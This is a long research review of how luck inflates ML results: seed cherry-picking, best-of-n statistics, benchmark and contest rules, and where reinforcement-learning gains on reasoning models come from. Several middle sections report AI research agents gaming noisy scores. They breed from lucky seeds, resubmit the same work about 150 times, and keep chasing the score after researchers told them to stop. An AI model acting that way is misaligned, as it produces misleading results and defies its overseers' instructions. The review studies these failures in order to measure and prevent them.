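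Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, show how large ordinary changes in prompts can be. They divided real prompts to OpenAI models by date, type of user and location, then trained smaller models on one portion of the data to answer prompts from another. On average, these models lost 73% of comparisons with models trained on data that matched the test prompts. The study does not examine whether the chatbots caused any of the differences. To find out, a company could randomly assign new users to two models and, several months later, compare which kinds of users were still active on each.

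## Picking lucky random seeds, by people and by AI research agents

A recommender that drives away unpredictable readers does face an easier audience, but a reported score can also rise just because someone repeats a training run or test with different random seeds and reports only the best result. People have long done this by hand. Research agents (AI systems that propose, run and score machine-learning experiments on their own) can do it hundreds of times in a day.

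### Why the best of several equal runs looks better

Suppose 20 training runs use the same method and data but different seeds, and their scores vary around an average of μ. Someone who picks a run at random can expect a score of μ, but picking the highest-scoring run gives a higher expected score, even though its method and data were the same.

If the scores are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n runs has an expected score of μ + cₙσ, where cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

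| Number of runs, n | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best, cₙ | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

The excess grows quickly at first and then very slowly. Five runs already give nearly half the excess that 100 runs give, so a researcher doesn't need a large search to get a misleading result.

The excess also depends on how much the scores vary. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two methods have the same average, the more variable one has the higher expected maximum. If both methods average 70 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0, the best of 20 runs will score about 70.9 for the first and 71.9 for the second. Comparing methods by their best results can therefore be unfair even when each gets the same number of runs.

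### Luck in the model and luck in the measurement

Some training seeds produce better models, but a model can also score well by luck in the measurement, because a test has a limited number of questions and a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Only the advantage from a lucky training seed carries over to a fresh test.

Suppose true quality varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0, so the best of 20 runs appears 1.87 points better than average. True quality accounts for 36% of the variance (0.6²/1.0²), and if scores are normally distributed, the same fraction of the winner's lead comes from true quality. On a fresh test, the winner should therefore score about 0.67 points above average,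 because the other 1.20 points came from measurement noise.

Better measurement makes the selection less misleading and more useful. If the test has four times as many questions, measurement noise falls to 0.4 points. The best of 20 then appears only 1.35 points better than average, but 0.93 of those points are real.

The fresh test needs new questions. Rerunning the same 30 questions averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but a model that happens to suit those questions will do well on them every time.

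A lucky model may still be worth deploying. It is 0.67 points better than a typical one (a policy effect of 0.67, in the terms used earlier), and the advantage doesn't depend on meeting the same levels again, as it would for an agent that had memorized its environment seeds. However, choosing the lucky model is no evidence that the method is better. Another laboratory that trains one model by the same method should expect no advantage, and comparing the best of 20 runs with a single run of an identical method would show a false lead of 1.87 points.

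### Retesting reasoning models

Researchers knew about this problem well before today's language models. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) cites two earlier papers on it. Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning results depend heavily on the seed, and Agarwal and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers with only a few runs should report their uncertainty, not just a single figure.

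Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found the same weakness in tests of models trained to reason about mathematics. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. They tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate answers, and scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points.

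They then retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten runs per model on the smallest benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and for models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning. The standard deviation across runs is in brackets.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% (4.8) | 22.3% (5.2) |
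| Open-RS1 | 28.9% (6.0) | 21.3% (4.2) |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% (7.7) | 22.7% (5.6) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% (5.5) | 24.0% (6.4) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% (4.3) | 27.0% (3.7) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% (6.6) | 30.3% (4.3) |

With a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the best of ten test runs of the starting model would score about 36% on AIME 2024. A researcher could therefore match FastCuRL's average score by choosing the best run, without any training.

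Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. They concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly across benchmarks.

Their comparison may be too strict in places. One chart compares the improved models' scores with the range of the starting model's individual runs, but an average over ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. By that standard, STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation in the answers. Its lead on AIME 2025 is only 1.7 points, or 0.7 standard errors. The gain held up over ten new runs on the 2024 problems but mostly disappeared on the 2025 problems, which suggests that the developers had fitted the model to the older test rather than picked a lucky seed.

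Reinforcement learning produced much clearer gains on models that had not already been trained to reason. For example, the Oat-Zero method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on a 500-problem benchmark, with standard deviations of 0.5 points or less.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. Fixing the seed cannot replace repeated runs, because the same model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. More test runs cannot measure luck in training, because each row of the table describes only one trained model.

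### Agents that breed from the best seed

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes research agents at Anthropic that made seed selection a repeated procedure. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed, where 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

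Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on a data set of human preferences between chatbot answers. They could not see the correct test labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

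This can compound. Suppose that in the earlier example each generation starts from the previous winner, and its 20 new seeds again vary by 0.6 points in true quality and 0.8 in measurement. If the measurement luck is new each time, five generations add 3.4 points of real quality, and the last winner appears 4.6 points better. But if the luck comes from a model's fit to a fixed set of test questions, later generations can inherit it, and the score rises by 9.3 points for the same 3.4-point gain in quality. Actual training would not repeat the same gain so regularly, but the gap between score and quality can grow with every generation. The agents' situation was closer to the inherited case, because the server scored every submission on the same test examples.

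Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed this and other exploits only when the cap was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. The slow growth of cₙ helps explain this. Cutting the number of seeds from 100 to 20 removes only a quarter of the expected excess, and even ten seeds leave an excess of 1.54 standard deviations.

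The agents' best score was 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two of the researchers, who had spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 therefore probably includes some luck, though the researchers do not estimate how much.

The researchers tested two of the agents' ideas on new data sets, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods. The highest-scoring idea worked on both mathematics and coding, so its score was not due only to a lucky model. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers also tried one of the top ideas in Anthropic's production training system, where the gain was 0.5 points, which is within noise. They suspect they had not adapted the idea well enough, because they tried only one simple way of eliciting the larger model's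 judgments.

A method can use many seeds without cherry-picking. One method the agents discovered trained 16 models with different seeds, discarded the most extreme predictions, and averaged the rest. It scored 0.93. Anyone who repeats the method gets a new set of 16 models, and averaging their predictions reduces the influence of any one seed. However, the user must train and run all 16 models.

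### Resubmitting the same work

Agents can also benefit from measurement noise without training anything new. Arcadia Impact, an AI alignment research group, ran teams of four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours at a time. Each submission received a score on a hidden test and a place on a shared leaderboard.

In one run, the agents were supposed to teach a language model groups of invented concepts. One agent decided that noise dominated the hidden score and made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings. The human researcher had thought the run went well. The team discovered the behavior when they copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve.

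In another task, the agents gathered evidence and wrote a blog post, which a language model graded. They soon realized that the grades were noisy, and all of them began resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher grade. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. If the grades are normally distributed, the best of 100 submissions of one text should score 2.51 standard deviations above that text's average, even though the text hasn't improved.

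The researchers told the agents to stop chasing the score and do good research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximize the score. A second run, with a different Claude model and no such interventions, had much the same result. One agent in that run restarted without its earlier conversation and began collecting new data, but it went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place on the leaderboard.

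### Selecting agents on a hidden grade

Selecting agents on a noisy score does not always make them exploit scores more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a research agent's code while keeping the underlying language model fixed. Each new version works on a set of engineering and machine-learning tasks, guided by scores it can see. A separate hidden test then grades its final solutions, and the system adopts the new version only if that version's average grade beats the best so far.

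Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and adopted seven. The researchers then tested three versions on writing faster low-level programs for graphics processors, a kind of task that had not been used in the selection. They counted a result as reward hacking when a speedup measured in isolation did not carry over to real training programs. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the final one.

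The overall fall amounts to about nine of the 38 test cases. That is roughly twice the standard error if the cases are independent, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The test also did not measure seed selection, though it does show that choosing agents by a grade does not always increase reward hacking. The hidden test may have helped, because the agents could not tune their solutions to the score that decided which version was kept.

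The final agent had acquired a rule meant to guard against lucky results. The rule lowered a candidate solution's score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates. But the penalty never changed the candidates' order, so it didn't affect which one the agent chose. Someone who read the code without testing it might have thought the rule worked.

Luck can still cause the selection process to pick the wrong agent. Srikanth and colleagues warn that if a rewrite wins through noise, all later rewrites build on it, so one bad comparison can derail the search. A lucky grade can also keep a better rewrite from being selected. If the current agent's grade is 0.01 too high, a rewrite that is truly better by 0.005 will probably lose to it. The researchers reduced the noise by running each task several times and averaging the results.

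More repetition quickly becomes expensive. The team also tested whether an improved agent was better at directing the rewriting, using three runs led by the improved agent and three led by a human-designed one. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, but the runs varied too much to show which agent was better. The researchers considered more runs prohibitively expensive.

### Parameter Golf's rules

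Competitions need rules that work even when entrants want to exploit noise. In Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in 2026, entrants had to train a language model in no more than ten minutes on eight H100 processors, and the model and its code had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score measured how well the model predicted unseen text.

*Record submissions*, a guide to the contest's rules, requires a new record to reduce the prediction error by at least 0.005 nats, a unit of information, and to include enough runs to establish that improvement at p < 0.01. That means that if the true improvement were no more than 0.005 nats, results this strong would occur less than 1% of the time. Entries that only make the same training faster are exempt from the statistical test.

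According to *OpenAI's Parameter Golf*, a guide from Runpod, which supplied computing power for the contest, three runs are typically enough. That is true only if results vary little between runs. In a standard one-sided t-test with three runs, the average must exceed the threshold by 4.0 times the standard deviation between runs, compared with 1.7 times for five runs and 0.9 times for ten.

The test also assumes that the entrant reports every run or chooses which to report without looking at the scores. An entrant could instead make 100 runs and submit the best three. Those three would be about 2.2 standard deviations better than average, and so close together that the method would look unusually consistent. They would usually pass the test even if the method's true average only just reached the bar.

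The rules therefore deal with seeds separately. Entrants may tune the training algorithm's settings over many runs, but trying large numbers of seeds to find a lucky initialization is against the spirit of the contest and can lead to disqualification. The restriction matters even if the lucky model really is better. The contest was meant to compare ten minutes of training, and an entrant who picks the best of a thousand ten-minute runs has used nearly seven days.

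The ban is hard to enforce, because a chosen seed looks like any other number. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions, most from people who mentioned using coding agents. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied its approach. OpenAI used an AI system to flag submissions for human review and independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. Checking whether a result is typical requires new seeds, because a rerun with the entrant's own seed can only confirm that the result is genuine.

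These rules also burden honest entrants. Three runs of training and evaluation can take up to an hour on the eight processors, and an improvement of 0.004 nats can never become a record, no matter how many runs support it.

### Running the finalists again

Searching with single runs and repeating only the most promising ones takes less compute. Jain and Linares used this approach with a research agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that trains controllers for spacecraft. The agent changes settings such as the size of the neural network and the length of training. It trains one controller for each combination of settings and uses the result to decide what to try next.

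When the search ends, a separate program audits the results by training each leading candidate with ten new seeds and reporting its average score instead of its best. The standard settings have already been run with ten seeds to measure the ordinary variation. The program accepts a candidate only if its average beats that of the standard settings by at least two standard deviations and the candidate meets all safety requirements with every seed.

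In one task, a spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone around its target. The score combined the final distance from the docking point with a penalty for time spent in the zone, so lower was better. The best single run scored 0.33, but the same settings averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A wider network was more reliable, averaging 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and was chosen in the audit instead. Both candidates improved on the standard settings, which had averaged 8.45.

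In the other task, a simpler rendezvous, repeating the runs hardly changed the result. The best single run ended an average of 0.094 meters from the target, and the settings finally chosen in the audit averaged 0.101 meters. The size of the correction thus depends on how much a design's results vary between runs, which can't be measured from a single run.

Luck can also lead researchers to credit the wrong change. Jain and Linares reset the settings in the docking task one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The learning rate seemed important when they estimated the ordinary variation between seeds from a small number of them. When they used ten seeds, the variation was large enough to explain the difference.

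The audit of the docking task needed at least 30 training runs, ten for the standard settings and ten for each of two candidates, while the search itself had used only 23. The audit's acceptance rule can also reject real improvements. If a candidate is truly better by one standard deviation, ten runs of each version are often enough to detect the difference, but the candidate will usually fail the rule, which requires an improvement of two standard deviations.

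The program also discards a repeated run if its training error is more than twice that of the original, in case the computer was overloaded. A seed that trains badly could produce an equally high error, and discarding it would make the settings seem more reliable than they are. The rule did not affect the docking result, which includes all ten seeds. The researchers ran the agent only once on each task, so they don't know how often another search would find equally good settings.

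### Lucky code for an ordinary idea

A research agent has to turn each idea into a program, and it can do so in many ways. Ning and colleagues studied how much a result depends on which program the agent writes. They gave language models fixed descriptions of ideas for improving a standard classifier on tables of data, and had them write several independent programs for each idea. The main experiment paired each of 18 data sets with four ideas. The researchers used five programs per idea to choose the best idea, and twelve new ones to measure how well it worked when implemented again.

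The researchers chose the idea with the best average score over five programs and kept its highest-scoring program. They compared two ways of writing the code, one limited to four calls to the language model and another that let the model work as an agent in a longer session. The table shows the average accuracy gain over the standard classifier, in percentage points.

| | Four calls | Agent session |
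|---|---|---|
| Chosen program, on the data used to choose it | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Chosen program, on other data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea, on the other data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The rows correspond roughly to the worked example, in which the best of 20 models appeared 1.87 points better, kept a 0.67-point lead on a fresh test, and gave no advantage to anyone who repeated the method. Here too, part of the gain vanished on new data, and another part came from the particular program rather than the idea behind it. The match is not exact because the amount of training data also changed between the first two rows.

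The average differences between the chosen program and the new ones, 0.38 and 0.45 points, came mostly from a few data sets, and the median differences were only 0.03 and 0.02. Some new programs also crashed or departed from the description, which lowered their average. Among programs that a language model judged faithful to the description, the difference for agent sessions was 0.33 points, but it fell to 0.01 when one data set was removed.

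Writing more programs per idea did not clearly lead to better choices. The main statistical tests found no clear difference between choosing ideas by one program's result and choosing by the average of five, or between choosing by the best of three and choosing by their average. The data support testing an idea with new code before claiming that it works, but they don't establish how many programs a search needs.

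Ning and colleagues also calculated whether to spend a limited budget on more programs or on more seeds. Let M be the variance between programs and R the variance between training seeds. With J programs and K seeds for each, the variance of an idea's average score is

M/J + R/(JK).

If writing a program takes c times as long as running one seed, using two seeds per program beats using one only when c is greater than 2M/R. This threshold was about 13 for one way of writing code and 9.5 for the other, but writing a program took only 2.6 and 3.7 times as long as running a seed, respectively. The best use of the budget was therefore to write more programs and run each with a single seed.

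This advice depends on the kind of experiment. Between 69% and 83% of these programs had the same accuracy with all three seeds, so there was little to learn from extra seeds. But for one candidate in the spacecraft docking task, the standard deviation between seeds was more than a third of the average score.

### Benchmarks that report the best test result

A benchmark can have the same bias in its scoring. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents on eight machine-learning problems. In the February 2026 version, each agent had three attempts at every problem, with up to 100 steps per attempt. Each attempt's score was the best test result from any step, and the researchers reported the best of the three attempts, also chosen by test result.

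With 300 equally good programs and normal noise, the best test result would be about 2.9 standard deviations above average. Real programs differ in quality, so some of the best result's lead would reflect a better program, but the scoring rule gives agents an incentive to produce as many results as possible. The AI Scientist completed all its steps, while Claude Code usually stopped early and completed only 7%, or about 21 steps over three attempts. The AI Scientist therefore had more chances both to find a good idea and to get a lucky result. With 21 equally good programs, the best result would be expected to be only about 1.9 standard deviations above average.

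Zou and colleagues changed the procedure in the May 2026 version. The benchmark now selects each attempt's program by its score on validation data and runs it once on a test set that the agent never sees. They also expanded the benchmark to 18 problems and gave all the agents the same language model and code editor.

Some conclusions also changed. In the February version, agents with more varied programs tended to do better, and The AI Scientist, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first on four of the eight problems. In the May version, the variety of solutions had no significant association with performance, and the original AI Scientist was one of the two weakest of six agents. An agent that simply kept each change that improved its validation score almost tied for first with a much more complex successor to The AI Scientist. The new selection rule may have contributed to these differences, but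 the problems, the language model and the code editor also changed.

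## Which problems a reinforcement-learning gain comes from

A gain that persists with new training seeds and new test questions can still have several causes. Pretraining teaches a language model to solve many problems some of the time. The pretrained model, usually called the base model, is therefore a starting condition of the training run, much as a prompt is a starting condition of a rollout. Reinforcement learning may make the model reliable on problems that the base model solved only occasionally, or it may teach the model to solve problems that the base model could not. A measured gain can also come from learning the answer format that the grader requires, from test questions that leaked into the training data, or from researchers underestimating the base model's performance.

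### What pass@k measures

The debate about these explanations relies heavily on pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers make n attempts at each problem, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k as

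1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. This estimate is correct on average, whereas putting c/n in place of p gives a result that is too low on average when k is above 1. With one success in eight attempts, for example, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 35/70 = 0.50, but substitution gives 0.41.

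Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 at the same time. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a benchmark 50% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raises the first success rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.5%.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.5% | 66.6% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| After training | 45.3% | 52.0% | 63.7% | 99.7% |

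On the easier half of the problems, at least one of 64 attempts was practically certain to succeed even before training, so there was nothing to gain. On the harder half, training lowered the chance of success within 64 attempts (pass@64) from 96% to 27%. The original and trained models are nearly equal again at 1,024 attempts, so the lower pass@64 does not mean that training erased the ability to solve the harder problems.

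A rise in pass@k at large k is just as ambiguous. If training raises a problem's pass rate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, pass@1,024 rises from 19% to 87%, even though the base model could already solve the problem. A run of 1,024 failures is still compatible with a pass rate of about 0.3%.

### The case for sharpening

In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports that the trained models did better with one attempt (pass@1), but the base models did better once the number of attempts reached the hundreds. On the competition problems in AIME 2024 and MATH-500, only 0–1% were solved by the trained model but not the base model. Researchers often call this "sharpening", because training makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

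But success at large k can include lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model's correct answers at large k are therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone checks the reasoning.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 school-mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. In both tests, the model always chose the most likely next token. The researchers then gave the base model 64 attempts at each problem with random sampling.

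| Attempts, k | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 91% | 100% |

The base model solved every problem at least once. But it was already right in nearly a quarter of single attempts, so most of these problems were not far beyond its ability. The sample is also small. If 10% of newly solved problems were beyond the base model, a sample of 29 would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

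Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-14B and tested it on 30 mathematics problems. Its pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 solved problems to 19. A model with a 1% pass rate on a problem solves it within 64 attempts 47% of the time, so two tests of the same model would disagree about that problem about half the time. Verma also reports that the trained model solved none of the problems the base model had missed. This result is more relevant to whether the model gained new capability, but there were only ten such problems.

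### The case for new capability

Researchers rarely know everything that a base model saw in pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 symbols. Its rules allow certain strings to contract into single symbols. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps, arranged in random chains. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a target symbol, and the reward depended only on the final symbol and the answer's format.

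The ordinary step-by-step solution fit within the 256-token answer limit only on the easiest of five levels. The base model solved none of the 16 test problems on each of the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems on both levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as contracting "bae" directly to "a", that were not among the steps in its pretraining data.

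These problems are hard because of the token limit, so a base model with more room might solve them by ordinary steps. The experiment therefore demonstrates a new procedure, but not that the problems were unsolvable without it. The shortcuts emerged reliably only if the pretraining data contained long runs of consecutive contractions. A similar number of scattered contractions did not have the same effect.

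The researchers found a similar result when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. Worked examples first taught it to remove one gate at a time. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved problems where the ordinary solution was too long, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, on four levels of such problems, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 within 16 attempts. It also learned to reduce "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. It applied this rule correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, although its training had neither demonstrated nor required it.

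In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they gave a model 256 attempts at every training problem and selected 20 problems that it solved rarely or never. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then applied GRPO to a wider selection of problems. Across five models, average pass@256 on AIME and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

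The base models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. But the trained models left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed 38 that the base models had solved. Some of the gains and losses are probably due to chance. The counts are also uncertain, because the paper reports 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, while its benchmark scores for that model imply 53.

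The models first learned from a teacher's solutions, so this result does not show that rewards alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve. The baselines also look too low. Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on MATH-500 before training and 34.4% after, but *Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) reports 81.7% for Qwen3-8B on other problems from the MATH data set, even with long reasoning turned off. If a short token limit or a strict answer format lowered the scores, part of the gain may come from learning to meet those conditions.

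Coverage, the share of problems a model solves within many attempts, can rise on one task and fall on another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 tended to rise while pass@1,024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34.0% to 51.0%.

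Cheng and colleagues explain both results by a change in how often the model uses each strategy. They compared the two models using 16 answers from each to every one of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers. These strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Coverage rises when training makes a rare but useful strategy more common and falls when it suppresses a strategy that some problems need.

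### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

A model can improve by choosing better strategies or by making fewer mistakes in the strategies it already uses. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) separated these two effects with an unfamiliar form of arithmetic that uses only 11 numbers, each represented by an arbitrary symbol. In evaluation problems, the model applies a list of operations to a given number, which suits working forward. In inversion problems, it has to find the original number from the result, which suits working backward.

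The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct worked solutions to problems with two to five steps. One version received only backward reasoning, another only forward reasoning, and a third a random mixture of the two. They then applied reinforcement learning on either short or long problems. The table shows accuracy on new problems with six to nine steps.

| Reasoning in the worked solutions | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
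|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

For a model that had seen only backward reasoning, training on long problems raised accuracy on inversion from 38.9% to 96.0%, while accuracy on evaluation stayed around 12%. This model had no other strategy to choose, so the gain came from better execution. The model that had seen both strategies also learned which one suited each type of problem.

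The single-strategy models give a rough estimate of each effect's contribution. With perfect selection but no improvement in execution, the mixed model would score about 68%, the average of 38.9% for backward reasoning on inversion and 97.1% for forward reasoning on evaluation. With fully trained execution but a random choice of strategy, it would score about 54%. Selection adds 21 points if it is added before execution improves (from 47% to 68%) and 41 points if it is added after (from 54% to 96%). The two figures differ because better execution helps more when the model also chooses the right strategy, the same kind of interaction as the one between policy and start effects. By this estimate, selection contributes the most to the gain, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues claim, only if it is added last.

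No new strategies were observed. Reinforcement learning also failed to teach the model to solve chains of three to five problems unless the worked solutions had already included chains of two.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and they get no credit if they run out of tokens first. Yang therefore divides a gain in pass@1 into finishing, reliability and reach. Leaving reach aside for now, let f be the share of attempts that finish and r the share of finished attempts that are correct, so that pass@1 is f · r. With f₀ and r₀ for the base model and f₁ and r₁ for the trained one, the gain is exactly the sum of two terms:

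- finishing: (f₁ − f₀) · r₁
- reliability: f₀ · (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, for a pass@1 of 42%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for a pass@1 of 67.5%. Finishing accounts for 22.5 points of the 25.5-point gain, and reliability accounts for 3. This split counts the 1.5-point interaction between the two as part of finishing.

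To calculate reach, Yang adds up the trained model's successes on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, then subtracts the base model's successes on problems where the trained model finished all eight and got every one wrong. The subtraction is needed because all eight attempts can easily fail on a problem with a low pass rate. Yang calculates the other two parts, finishing and reliability, so that all three add up exactly to the gain.

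Yang applied this method to 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from models that already reasoned at length. With budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the change. Some base models mainly needed a larger token budget. On problems where the trained models had gained by finishing more often within 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the base models scored 44%. When the base models could use 64,000 tokens, their score on these problems rose to 80%.

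Yang also tested each model on 300 physics problems, using the token limit from that model's training. On average, reliability contributed 2.6 percentage points to the gain, finishing 1.7 and reach 0.3. For the 16 models whose base model rarely ran out of tokens, reliability contributed 3.2 points and finishing only 0.2. Some of the reliability gain may be due to the grader. In a check of 40 problems that trained models got right more often, 12 of the improvements came only from the form of the answer or from grading.

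Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The base model got 56 more attempts in 121 of these cases and solved 87. After further sampling and reading, only five of the 144 held up as real advances in physics.

This definition of reach is strict, because if the base model never solves a problem but runs out of tokens even once in eight attempts, the trained model's successes on it count as finishing or reliability. In a second round of tests on 16 of the models, such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain where the base model usually had enough tokens and a third where it did not. The overlong problems in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment would also not count toward reach if the base model ran out of tokens on them. So the two papers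 disagree partly because they define a new ability differently.

### Gains by initial pass rate

Another way to locate a gain is to group problems by the base model's pass rate. Each group contributes its share of the test multiplied by the rise in its pass rate, and the total gain is the sum of these contributions.

In Zhu and Han's earlier results for ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose by 21.1 points over all 200 held-out problems, and by 23.3 points on the 22 that the untrained model had never solved. Those 22 problems make up 11% of the test, so they contributed about 2.6 of the 21.1 points. The other 18.5 points came from problems that the untrained model had solved at least once.

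The attempts used to group problems should not also serve as the baseline, because problems selected for repeated failure are partly selected for bad luck, as in the hint experiment. In the test with larger token budgets, Yang avoided this error by using four attempts to select problems and four others to score them.

### False gains and their controls

Grading answers with and without a required format can show whether a model has only learned to present its answers better. Du and colleagues graded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct both ways. Strict grading required the correct answer to be inside a particular wrapper, while lenient grading ignored the wrapper. A short period of reinforcement learning raised the strict score much more than the lenient one.

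Du and colleagues then identified patterns of activity inside the network that training had strengthened, most of them related to formatting. Adding these patterns to the untrained model raised its strict score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% from reinforcement learning. However, another 2,000 steps of training raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also produced gains that formatting cannot explain.

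Lin and colleagues found another gain that required little new learning. They changed the weights of Qwen3-0.6B along a single direction, which they identified from the model's own answers without using rewards. They did use a model trained by reinforcement learning to choose the size of the change. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by 13.8 percentage points, and answers became about four times as long. Forty steps of reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 26.4 points on average, so bringing out the model's existing habit of longer reasoning was enough to get about half that gain.

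A further control is to train a second copy of the model with rewards that carry no information about correctness. Du and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) for the finding that even these rewards can raise accuracy by drawing out tendencies from pretraining. If correct rewards raise a score by 20 points and random rewards raise it by 15, only 5 points depend on the rewards being correct. All 20 points are still a policy effect, because the test has not changed, but the control helps explain why the policy improved.

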